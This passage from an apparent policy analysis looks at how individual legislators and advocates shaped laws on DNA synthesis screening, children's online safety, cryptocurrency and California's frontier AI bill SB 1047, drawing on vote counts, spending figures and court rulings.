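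Warnock had no vote in the House of Commons, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 adopted both the 14-day limit and the licensing authority. The Act is good evidence of the committee's influence but weaker evidence of Warnock's own originality, because an American ethics board had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. The United States never made that proposal law. In Britain, the government had asked the committee for advice and could later introduce a bill in its own parliamentary time, while Powell needed Parliament to finish with his bill before the time available ran out.

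### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from companies or print it on a benchtop machine. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which showed that a malicious buyer might do the same with a more dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The seller compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before filling a suspicious order. Many companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

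California assemblymember Rudy Salas tried to make screening of synthetic DNA compulsory in 2020, but the bill died in committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second attempt in 2021, objecting to how it would fund a new state programme and to a possible patchwork of state and federal rules. In 2022 Salas settled for a law about how public universities buy synthetic DNA. In 2024 the federal government issued a screening framework that researchers with federal grants had to follow.

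In 2026 Assemblymember Marc Berman carried AB 1864, which avoided most of Newsom's objections. It created no state programme and only required sellers to follow the federal framework. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. The AI company Anthropic supported it, and nobody had registered opposition by its June hearing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September.

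| Bill | Authors | Main requirement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1864 | Marc Berman | Sellers of DNA and benchtop machines must follow the 2024 federal framework, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day | Law |
| New York A3283 and S9279 | Alex Bores and Michael Gianaris | Sellers must follow screening rules that the health department would write | Passed the Assembly in March 2026; Senate version reached the floor calendar |
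| Federal H.R. 3029 | Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick | Research and voluntary standards, with no duty to screen | Passed the House; in a Senate committee since July 2026 |
| Federal S. 3741 | Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar | The Commerce Department must write rules that make sellers screen orders and customers | In a Senate committee since January 2026 |

H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill with the same aim as Cotton and Klobuchar's, was introduced only on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. It is still in committee. All three federal bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

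The White House has already acted without Congress, replacing the 2024 framework on 5 November with a stricter policy under which researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It still does not cover privately funded buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. California's new law recognises only the 2024 version, so Californian sellers with federally funded customers will have to meet both standards unless the legislature amends the law.

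Large DNA companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed federal screening bills, unlike the biologists of 1977. They already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) consider this support unusual and warn that rules could also entrench the largest companies. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018, compared with 18 since 2022. They attribute the increase partly to the pandemic and to fears that AI could help people design weapons.

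So many legislators from both parties now propose screening that no single author seems essential to keeping it on the agenda. Salas more plausibly made a difference, because he proposed a mandate in 2020, when the subject had far less attention. Berman's bill took its technical content from federal officials, but it turned their condition for grants into a duty for every seller in the state. Finding an author for it was probably easy once industry had stopped objecting. Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, may be harder to replace, since a federal mandate needs votes from a party that usually dislikes new regulation. Even so, the only screening bill to pass either chamber of Congress is Salinas and McCormick's, which the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, recommends as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

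## Social media: children's safety laws in Britain, America and Australia

Enoch Powell's bill on embryo research ran out of parliamentary time, as bills without government support usually do. In 2017 Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, avoided this problem by amending a bill that ministers needed. The government could not drop the Data Protection Bill to escape an unwelcome amendment, because the bill filled in details that the GDPR left to each country, and the GDPR would take effect on 25 May 2018.

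### A peer's amendment

The GDPR let each country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children could consent to a website's use of their data, and Britain chose 13. Kidron's first amendment accepted that age only for services that met minimum standards of "age-appropriate design". Hansard's *Data Protection Bill* (2017) records the debate on 6 November, in which the minister, Lord Ashton, refused the amendment. He said children might move to less responsible sites, lie about their age or hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). He also thought online safety too broad a subject for a data protection bill. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data law, had also found that the amendment would not cover companies that processed data on a basis other than consent, such as a contract, which they can often do. Kidron withdrew the amendment.

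Five weeks later the government backed a new version. *Tough code of practice for websites will aim to protect children online* (Elgot, 2017) reported that ministers might otherwise have lost a vote in the Lords, where they had no majority. Labour and the Liberal Democrats supported Kidron, as did Dido Harding, a Conservative peer who had run the internet provider TalkTalk. The new version required the Commissioner to write a code for any service "likely to be accessed by children", whether or not the service relied on consent. Kidron told the Lords that this wider scope would have been impossible without the government's help.

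Several peers said that the code would not exist without Kidron, according to Hansard (2017). Peers often praise each other generously, so the minister's change of position and its timing are better evidence of her influence. No scandal forced the change, as the Cambridge Analytica story did not break until three months later.

Britain would probably have protected children online in some way without Kidron. A Lords committee on which she sat had already called for government intervention, ministers were preparing an internet safety strategy, and Parliament passed a broad Online Safety Act in 2023. But she seems to have influenced both the use of data law for this purpose, which ministers had argued against, and the code's minimum standards. Ashton told the Lords that the government's list of standards, including private settings by default and limits on features that keep users online, was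 similar to the one Kidron had proposed in November.

### What companies changed

*Code standards*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, lists the finished code's 15 standards. A service must give children "high privacy" settings by default and switch off location tracking. It must also switch off profiling, which uses a child's data to choose what to show them, unless it has a compelling reason not to. It may not nudge children into providing unnecessary data. A company can either establish its users' ages with reasonable certainty or apply the standards to everyone. The code is not binding, but the Commissioner must take it into account when enforcing data law, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

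Companies had until September 2021 to comply. That August, Axios' *Spooked by new laws, tech doubles down on kids' privacy* (2021) described them as scrambling to change their settings. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 child privacy and safety changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. They announced 42 of these in 2021, compared with an average of about 16 a year over the whole period. About half of the 128 were changes to default settings, such as making teenagers' accounts private.

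The count includes changes made for other reasons, and damaging revelations about Facebook also came out in 2021. The companies' own statements connect some changes to the code more directly. A TikTok executive told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations", and Google told another committee that it had added protections for children and teenagers to comply. But companies like to seem responsible, and only eight of the 50 that Wood wrote to sent any information. Wood's publisher is a research centre run jointly by the London School of Economics (LSE) and 5Rights, the charity Kidron founded. Kidron also co-wrote the foreword.

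The centre's later findings are less favourable to the code. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four companies' most common changes since 2024 have been tools such as parental controls rather than safer defaults. Few families use them. Snap told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, or less than 1%. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, points out that counting changes shows only that companies respond to regulation, not that children are safer.

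In 2025 Kidron and the government amended another data bill to give the code's principles a firmer legal basis (5Rights Foundation, *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*).

### The code in California

The Hill's *Democrats urge online platforms to extend UK child protections to US* reports that three Democrats in Congress wrote to the largest companies in 2021, asking them to give American children the same protections as the British code. In 2022 the California assemblymembers Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the code. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2273* (2022) names 5Rights and the advocacy group Common Sense as the bill's sources, and records a 72–0 vote in the Assembly. Governor Newsom signed the bill that September.

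Techdirt's *Why Is A British Baroness Drafting California Censorship Laws?* objected to Kidron's part in the California bill. Outside groups sponsor a large share of California's laws, and 5Rights, unlike many sponsors, announced its role. 5Rights seems to have mattered most, since it supplied the idea and the model text and could probably have found another legislator to introduce a bill that nobody in the Assembly voted against. By early 2023 seven other states were considering bills based on California's, according to Byte Back's *Legislating Data Privacy Series* (2023).

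American courts can block a law that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, whereas no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. In December 2022 NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, sued to block California's child safety law. A year earlier, a TikTok executive had told a Senate subcommittee that the company "strongly and enthusiastically" supported child safety laws like Britain's.

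The law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. Critics argued that this would make companies suppress lawful speech on the state's behalf. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in August 2024. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed both the ruling and the court's statement that privacy rules are often constitutional if they do not depend on what people say.

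In March 2026 the same court considered more of the law. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court kept blocking the limits on using children's data and the ban on manipulative design because they were probably too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. The British code bars companies from using children's data in ways "detrimental to their wellbeing", and a regulator can settle what that means through guidance and discussion. An American court is more likely to ask whether a company could have known what the law meant from its text.

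Both sides claimed to have won. NetChoice said that five of the six main provisions it had challenged were still blocked. But the lower court had blocked the whole law, and EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the return of the rest in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the ruling revived the requirements to estimate users' ages and to give children private settings by default, but the state might not be able to enforce them for some time.

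Wicks also carried a second bill in 2026, AB 2246. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026) describes it as repeating parts of the first law without the provisions that federal courts had found unconstitutional. The state senate passed it 39–0 in August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026). Wicks's persistence may matter more here than her authorship did in 2022. Repairing a damaged law attracts less attention than passing the first of its kind, so fewer legislators are likely to volunteer. Even so, California has been unable to enforce the code for most of the time since first passing it in 2022.

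### The Kids Online Safety Act

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In February 2022 the two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

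Haugen's disclosures probably explain why the bill gained attention so quickly. They do not fully explain why Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn sponsored it, since their subcommittee had held a hearing on children's privacy that May, before the documents came out. Senator Ed Markey, one of the Democrats who had written to the companies about the British code, was already trying to update the federal law on children's privacy. Congress would therefore have discussed the subject without Blumenthal and Blackburn, but it might not have considered their particular remedy.

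That remedy was a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Civil liberties groups objected that companies would delete anything that might lead to a penalty, including material that helps gay or depressed teenagers. They also feared that state attorneys general would enforce the duty against speech they disliked. The bill's sponsors replied that the duty concerned the design of a service rather than individual posts. In early 2024 they removed the attorneys general's power to enforce it, and several gay and transgender rights groups dropped their opposition. Reviews of policy entrepreneurs tend to leave out this kind of bargaining.

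Parents whose children had died or suffered after online abuse did much of the lobbying. *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024) describes one of them, Maurine Molak, on her fourteenth trip to Congress. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House Republican leaders, who said they were worried about censorship, never allowed a vote on it.

The bill received 31 more Senate votes than the 60 needed to end debate, but the extra votes did not help it in the House. Blumenthal and Blackburn had put the issue on the agenda, shaped the bill and won over nearly all their Senate colleagues, but they did not control the House's schedule. Slaughter's genetic discrimination bill had met the same obstacle until the other party took control of the House.

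Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in 2025, and this time the House wrote its own version, the KIDS Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), it combined parts of 14 bills and left out the duty of care. The House passed the package on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, under a fast procedure that required two thirds of those voting, or 256. The two senators called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

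On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty of care, without a recorded vote. The same day it approved three bills on children and AI, covering privacy, chatbots and toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, 2026). By then children's safety was firmly on the agenda, but Congress had only a few working weeks left before the midterm elections (CT Mirror, 2026). Both versions of KOSA will expire in early January 2027 unless the House and Senate agree on a text first.

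The bill's sponsors may have been wrong to refuse the House version, which would have given them a law, though without the duty of care they most wanted. If they hold out and a later Congress passes that duty, their refusal will have led to a stronger law, but otherwise it will have kept even the weaker protections from being enacted. In 2025 Blackburn also cited the lack of a federal law as a reason to vote against a freeze on state AI laws.

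### Australia's age limit

Australia went from a state premier's proposal to a national law in about six months. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and told him to do something about it. In May 2024 Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, to work out how a state could ban young children from social media. French's report, which included a draft bill, was published in September, and days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national law. The government introduced its bill on 21 November, gave the public about a day to comment to a Senate inquiry, and got the bill through Parliament by the end of the following week.

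Malinauskas had an advantage over most legislators because, as a premier, he could commission a draft law from a respected judge and credibly threaten to pass it. That threat gave the federal government a reason to act before the states adopted different rules. But Rupert Murdoch's newspapers were also campaigning for a minimum age of 16, and the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, had promised one in June. Australia would probably have adopted an age limit within a year or two even without Malinauskas.

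The text of the federal law also suggests that Malinauskas affected its timing more than its content. French's draft would have banned children under 14 and required parents' consent at 14 and 15. The federal law sets the limit at 16, whether or not parents consent. That is closer to the newspapers' campaign and to Haidt, who recommends no social media before 16. Haidt's influence is harder to assess. His book gave politicians in several countries a clear story and a simple rule, but it became a bestseller partly because many parents were already worried.

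Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are the main cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness since the early 2010s. Critics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski reply that the evidence mostly shows correlation. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Wood cites Odgers's 2020 review of 40 studies, which found no causal link between social media use and adolescents' mental health, and a study of 72 countries that found no sign that Facebook's spread had harmed wellbeing.

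Haidt answers that such studies miss a harm to whole groups. He argues that a girl who quits Instagram by herself may feel worse because her friends are still there, even though they would all be better off if they quit together. This is a serious argument for passing a law rather than just advising parents, but it also makes his claim harder to test, because an experiment would have to remove whole groups of friends. A national age limit tests this only if most children actually leave.

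Australia's law has so far reduced the share of children under 16 with social media accounts, but many still have them. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. It does not penalise children or parents. By mid-December platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicate or unused, or belonged to younger children. Surveys are a better guide to the law's effect. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the national online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months afterwards.

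The results also bear on the objections that Lord Ashton made to Kidron's amendment in 2017.

| Predicted problem | Finding after three months |
|---|---|
| Children lie about their age | 37.1% of those who kept accounts had listed their age as 16 or over |
| Children use VPNs | Less common |
| Children move to other services | More frequent messaging and online gaming; use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8% |

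Many children kept their accounts without having to evade age checks, however. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Better enforcement could therefore reduce the number of accounts or lead more children to evade the checks.

The regulator found little change in children's wellbeing, but this is weak evidence against Haidt because so few children lost their accounts. Suppose losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by a fifth of the typical spread between children, which would be a useful gain. If one child in ten lost an account, average wellbeing would rise by only a fiftieth of that spread, too little for a follow-up survey of about 1,000 families to detect reliably. The survey also has no comparison group, since the law covers the whole country. The share of children who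 thought that those without social media were missing out did fall, from 43.3% to 36.3%, which fits Haidt's argument about groups.

The proportion of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, perhaps because children were hiding it. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, responded to disappointment with the results by saying that the law's effects will be measured "over generations", according to Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. Habits may well take years to change, but if the law cannot be judged for a generation, nobody can show in the meantime that it has failed. The evaluation's 12- and 24-month surveys should provide an earlier test.

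Age checks also burden adults, because a platform cannot identify its younger users without estimating everyone's age. American digital rights groups have objected to the KIDS Act for this reason, arguing that people should not have to identify themselves to read or speak lawfully. Kidron's code partly avoids the problem by letting a service give every user the protections meant for children. A platform cannot avoid age checks in the same way under an age limit, because it would have to exclude everyone.

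Other governments are acting without waiting for better evidence. Kidron's code tried to make services in Britain safe enough for children to use, but the country now plans to introduce its own social media ban for under-16s in 2027, according to Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026).

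## Crypto: champions of an industry and critics of its risks

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital tokens that people can hold and trade without a bank. A blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers, records who owns them. The most successful policy entrepreneurs in crypto wanted laws that would help this young industry grow, whereas children's safety laws restrain companies that already have billions of users. On Wilson's theory, laws that favour an industry should pass more easily than laws against it.

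### Wyoming's thirteen laws

Caitlin Long, a Wyoming native and former Morgan Stanley executive, tried to donate bitcoin to her old university and ran into legal obstacles, according to Gemini, a crypto exchange. She brought the problem to state legislators. Tyler Lindholm, a young libertarian Republican in the state house, took it up and presented crypto laws as a way to replace income the state was losing. BreakerMag's *Bulls, Bills, and Blue Sky Thinking* describes their coalition of volunteers, which included a former political fundraiser and an accountant, and says that "pretty much every banker in the region" opposed them.

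A House committee had killed an earlier cryptocurrency bill by 5 votes to 4, according to the local news site WyoFile. In 2018, with Long leading the effort, the legislature passed five crypto laws. One exempted virtual currencies from property tax, and another exempted certain tokens from the state's rules on securities, such as shares. The total reached 13 in 2019, by Santos's count in *Wyoming Blockchain Legislation*.

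The most ambitious of these laws created a new type of bank. Many banks refused to serve crypto companies because of their complicated duties under money-laundering law, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a states' rights group that favoured the bill. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) explains that the new bank can do everything a traditional bank does except lend. The Wyoming version must hold liquid assets worth at least as much as its deposits, whereas an ordinary bank lends out most of its deposits and can fail if too many customers want their money at once.

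The law can be traced to the state's Blockchain Task Force by its draft number, 19LSO-0055. Land sent the task force a draft with that number in September 2018 (*Special Purpose Depository Institutions Draft Bill Overview*, 2018), and CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026) lists the same number for the law approved on 26 February 2019. Lindholm co-chaired the task force, and CoinDesk credits Long with spearheading its work. But a legislative committee formally sponsored the bill, so Lindholm would get no credit for it in an effectiveness score.

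Long was probably harder to replace than Lindholm. Euromoney's *Can the Cowboy State sell crypto to the Fed?* names state senator Chris Rothfuss among several others heavily involved in creating the task force, and one of them could have led it. Since the earlier bill failed by a single vote, Wyoming might soon have passed some crypto law without Long. But the state would have been much less likely to pass 13 in two years, including a bank charter that no other state had.

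Long told BreakerMag that the coalition's volunteer status gave its mission "purity", but she later founded a company, Avanti, to use the new charter. Avanti received one, according to RegTrax, a Stanford database. The charter proved less useful than its supporters had hoped, because it did not oblige the Federal Reserve to give a bank direct access to its payment system. The Fed refused Avanti, by then renamed Custodia, that access in January 2023, and federal courts upheld the refusal.

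Other states copied individual Wyoming laws more than the whole package. Nebraska created a similar bank charter in 2021. Colorado and Montana exempted some tokens from securities rules in 2019, and Tennessee and Utah later followed Wyoming in giving legal status to organisations that their members run through a blockchain. However, most states took their basic property rules for digital assets from a model text that national law-reform bodies published in 2022.

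### What survived of Lummis and Gillibrand's bill

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, joined the US Senate in 2021, and Lindholm became her state policy director. In June 2022 Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a single bill to settle the tax, banking and securities treatment of crypto. It never got a committee vote, but parts of it reappeared in later bills.

| Federal bill | Lead authors | Main aim | How far it got |
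|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Asset Sanctions Compliance Enhancement Act (2022) | Elizabeth Warren, Brad Sherman | Stop Russians from using crypto to evade sanctions | No committee vote |
| Responsible Financial Innovation Act (2022) | Lummis, Gillibrand | Rules for the whole industry | No committee vote |
| Digital Asset Anti-Money Laundering Act (2022) | Warren, Roger Marshall | Bank-style customer checks for much of the industry | No committee vote |
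| GENIUS Act (2025) | Bill Hagerty | Rules for stablecoins | Law |
| Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (2025) | French Hill | Divide oversight of crypto trading between two agencies | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |

A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The 2022 bill required issuers to hold reserves worth at least as much as the coins they issued. In April 2024 Lummis and Gillibrand introduced a separate stablecoin bill, which let certain state-regulated companies issue up to $10 billion of stablecoins. Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the GENIUS Act in February 2025 with both of them as cosponsors. The act also requires full reserves and lets issuers with up to $10 billion of coins choose state regulation. The Senate passed it 68–30 and the House 308–122, and President Trump signed it on 18 July 2025.

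These similarities are only moderate evidence that Lummis and Gillibrand shaped the law. Senator Pat Toomey had published a draft bill requiring full reserves two months before their first bill, and a House committee approved its own stablecoin bill in 2023. The $10 billion threshold is also common in American banking law. Because similar bills were circulating, Congress would probably have passed much the same law without Hagerty, and perhaps without Lummis and Gillibrand too.

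The market-structure bill, known as the Clarity Act, concerns which agency should police crypto trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and other investments, while the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates markets in contracts on goods such as wheat and oil. Lummis and Gillibrand's 2022 bill would have given most tokens to the CFTC through a new category, the "ancillary asset". This is a token that a company sells as part of an investment deal but that gives the buyer no share in the company. In 2025 Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, including Lummis, wrote a market-structure draft that used the same term and even the same title. This is the best evidence that the failed bill affected later legislation, because other drafters would have been unlikely to choose that category independently.

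By September 2026 the bill was more than 600 pages long. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents saw the CFTC's large role as a way for the industry to avoid strict supervision, and that executives denied this. Crypto companies were also in conflict with banks, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026). On 15 September the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to take up the bill, 11 votes short of the 60 it needed.

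The bill expires on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*), and Democrats will control the next Congress. According to an industry study cited by Bulusu (2026) in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, passage before the bill expires was possible but unlikely. In early December Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, put the odds of reviving even parts of the bill below 50% (Basis Desk, 2026, *Patrick Witt*).

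### Warren, Sherman and the fall of FTX

The legislators who warned about crypto's risks passed none of their own bills on it. Sherman, a California Democrat, asked House colleagues in 2019 to help introduce a bill to stop Americans from buying cryptocurrency, but no such ban ever came to a vote, even though he chaired the House subcommittee on investor protection in 2022. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attracted more than a dozen cosponsors for her money-laundering bill. The Senate Banking Committee still did not vote on it, although its chair, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, was also a critic of crypto.

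The critics also had an unusually good focusing event when the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX had used billions of dollars of customers' money to prop up a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Committees in both chambers held hearings within weeks. The collapse also badly hurt the chances of a Senate bill to give the CFTC more power over crypto, because Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it. In June 2023 the SEC sued two of the largest remaining exchanges, Coinbase and Binance.

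But Congress passed no law to protect the customers of crypto exchanges. Republicans, who were friendlier to the industry, had won control of the House three days before the bankruptcy. The critics' leading bill, which Warren introduced a month after FTX failed, also targeted money laundering, and its customer checks would not have stopped the exchange from misusing its customers' money. In Kingdon's terms, the bills closest to a solution were those meant to give the industry a legal framework.

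The industry's allies could therefore use FTX as an argument for their own bill. In October 2026 Lummis said that Democrats who voted against taking up the Clarity Act had rejected rules to protect customers' funds. But the Senate had not voted on those rules separately (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026).

The critics had more success blocking bills. Brown's committee never sent a broad crypto bill to the Senate floor while he was chair. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat since 2025, opposed both the GENIUS Act, which passed easily, and the Clarity Act, which did not. Her effect on the second result is hard to isolate because other Democrats had their own objections, including the Trump family's profits from crypto.

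### Testing the money explanation

Many people credit the industry's gains to its election spending rather than to any legislator. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, write that in 2024 the industry helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers, who then passed the stablecoin law. Most of the money goes through Fairshake, a super PAC registered in March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Coinbase was Fairshake's largest donor in the 2024 election, giving $46.5 million, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024* (2024). Investors in AI have since formed similar super PACs.

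Fairshake has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. The table shows what each spent directly to support or oppose candidates. The 2023–24 figures come from the Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025), and the later ones from PaidForPolitics' *Crypto* (2026), which compiles the commission's filings.

| Super PAC | 2023–24 | 2025 to 11 November 2026 |
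|---|---|---|
| Defend American Jobs | $57.8 million | $105.0 million |
| Fairshake | $40.7 million | $19.4 million |
| Protect Progress | $34.5 million | $30.3 million |
| Total | $133.0 million | $154.7 million |

Press reports sometimes give much larger sums for Fairshake because it transfers money to its affiliates. The three committees paid out a total of $291 million in 2023–24, but that figure counts the transferred money twice. Even with the lower figure, the three together would have been the fifth-largest super PAC by direct spending.

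The money had less effect on the stablecoin vote than its size would lead one to expect. The three winning Senate candidates the network spent the most to elect in 2024 were Bernie Moreno, who defeated Brown in Ohio, and the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. All three voted for the GENIUS Act, but it would have had 65 votes without them, and the Republicans whom Gallego and Slotkin defeated would probably have supported it too. The Ohio race also did not decide who chaired the Banking Committee, because Republicans won a 53-seat majority and Brown would have lost the chair even if he had kept his seat. The change of party control and a president who wanted crypto laws explain the timing of the act better than the spending does.

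Money could still have influenced members of Congress who feared being attacked. Early in 2024 Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and she lost the primary. That May, 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier market-structure bill. Some may have been thinking of Porter, but spending records would not show whether a member changed position to avoid an attack.

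The 2026 election is a good test of how much there was to fear from the industry's spending. Brown ran again in Ohio and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but White calculates that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Picking sides by coin toss in those 18 races would produce about nine wins, give or take two. About half of the money went to candidates who lost.

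This doesn't show that the spending had no effect, because the network may have chosen candidates who would otherwise have lost by more. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) also notes that 26 seats drew about $150,000 each, and such sums may be meant to reward allies rather than change results. But fear of the industry was not enough to win the Clarity Act vote in September, six months after the network spent $10 million against a Democrat in the Illinois Senate primary. The industry had won the earlier vote on the stablecoin law, and it lost this one with more money and many of the same congressional allies, so neither money nor authorship can explain both results. The stablecoin law was narrower, and 18 Democrats voted for it.

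### An author with an industry behind them

An organised industry makes an individual author easier to replace. Slaughter had to keep pushing her genetic discrimination bill for thirteen years, largely through her own office. Crypto companies can pay people to maintain a draft and offer it to any of dozens of friendly members. When a bill fails or its author retires, most of the knowledge and contacts remain. The industry's backing also makes it harder to tell whose idea a clause was, since companies can suggest the same wording to several offices.

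Individuals seem to have mattered most before that support existed, as Long did in Wyoming in 2018, or when they wrote something distinctive, like the ancillary asset. Critics of an industry rarely have anyone to recruit their successors. Banks opposed parts of the crypto bills, but they were protecting their own business and had little reason to promote Warren's proposals.

Some of Congress's main writers of crypto legislation are now leaving. Bryan Steil, who wrote the House's stablecoin bill in 2025 and chaired its digital assets subcommittee, lost his seat despite nearly $2 million in crypto spending on the race (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Lummis did not seek re-election, and her term ends on the day the Clarity Act expires. The industry should have little trouble finding another senator to reintroduce the bill, but getting it a hearing may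 be harder because Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee.

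## State AI safety bills and their authors

Warren and Sherman could not pass their bills on the risks of crypto. State legislators who wanted to regulate AI did better. In 2025, California and New York passed the first state laws on the dangers of the most advanced AI models, though both laws require much less of companies than their authors first proposed.

### Wiener's first bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It concerned disasters that frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, might cause or help people cause, such as attacks with biological weapons. According to Wiener's office, the bill's outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI).

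According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the bill's first version would have made developers decide whether a model had a "positive safety determination". This meant a reasonable belief that the model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. Wiener dropped this test in one of many amendments. In August, partly to meet objections from Anthropic, he also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a violation had caused harm.

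The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still placed many requirements on developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have to publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and a new state board would approve changes to the computing threshold. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have to identify customers using them to train such models.

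If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

The Assembly passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but asked for rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection probably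 did not decide the veto, since he signed a bill with the same computing threshold a year later.

### The expert group and SB 53

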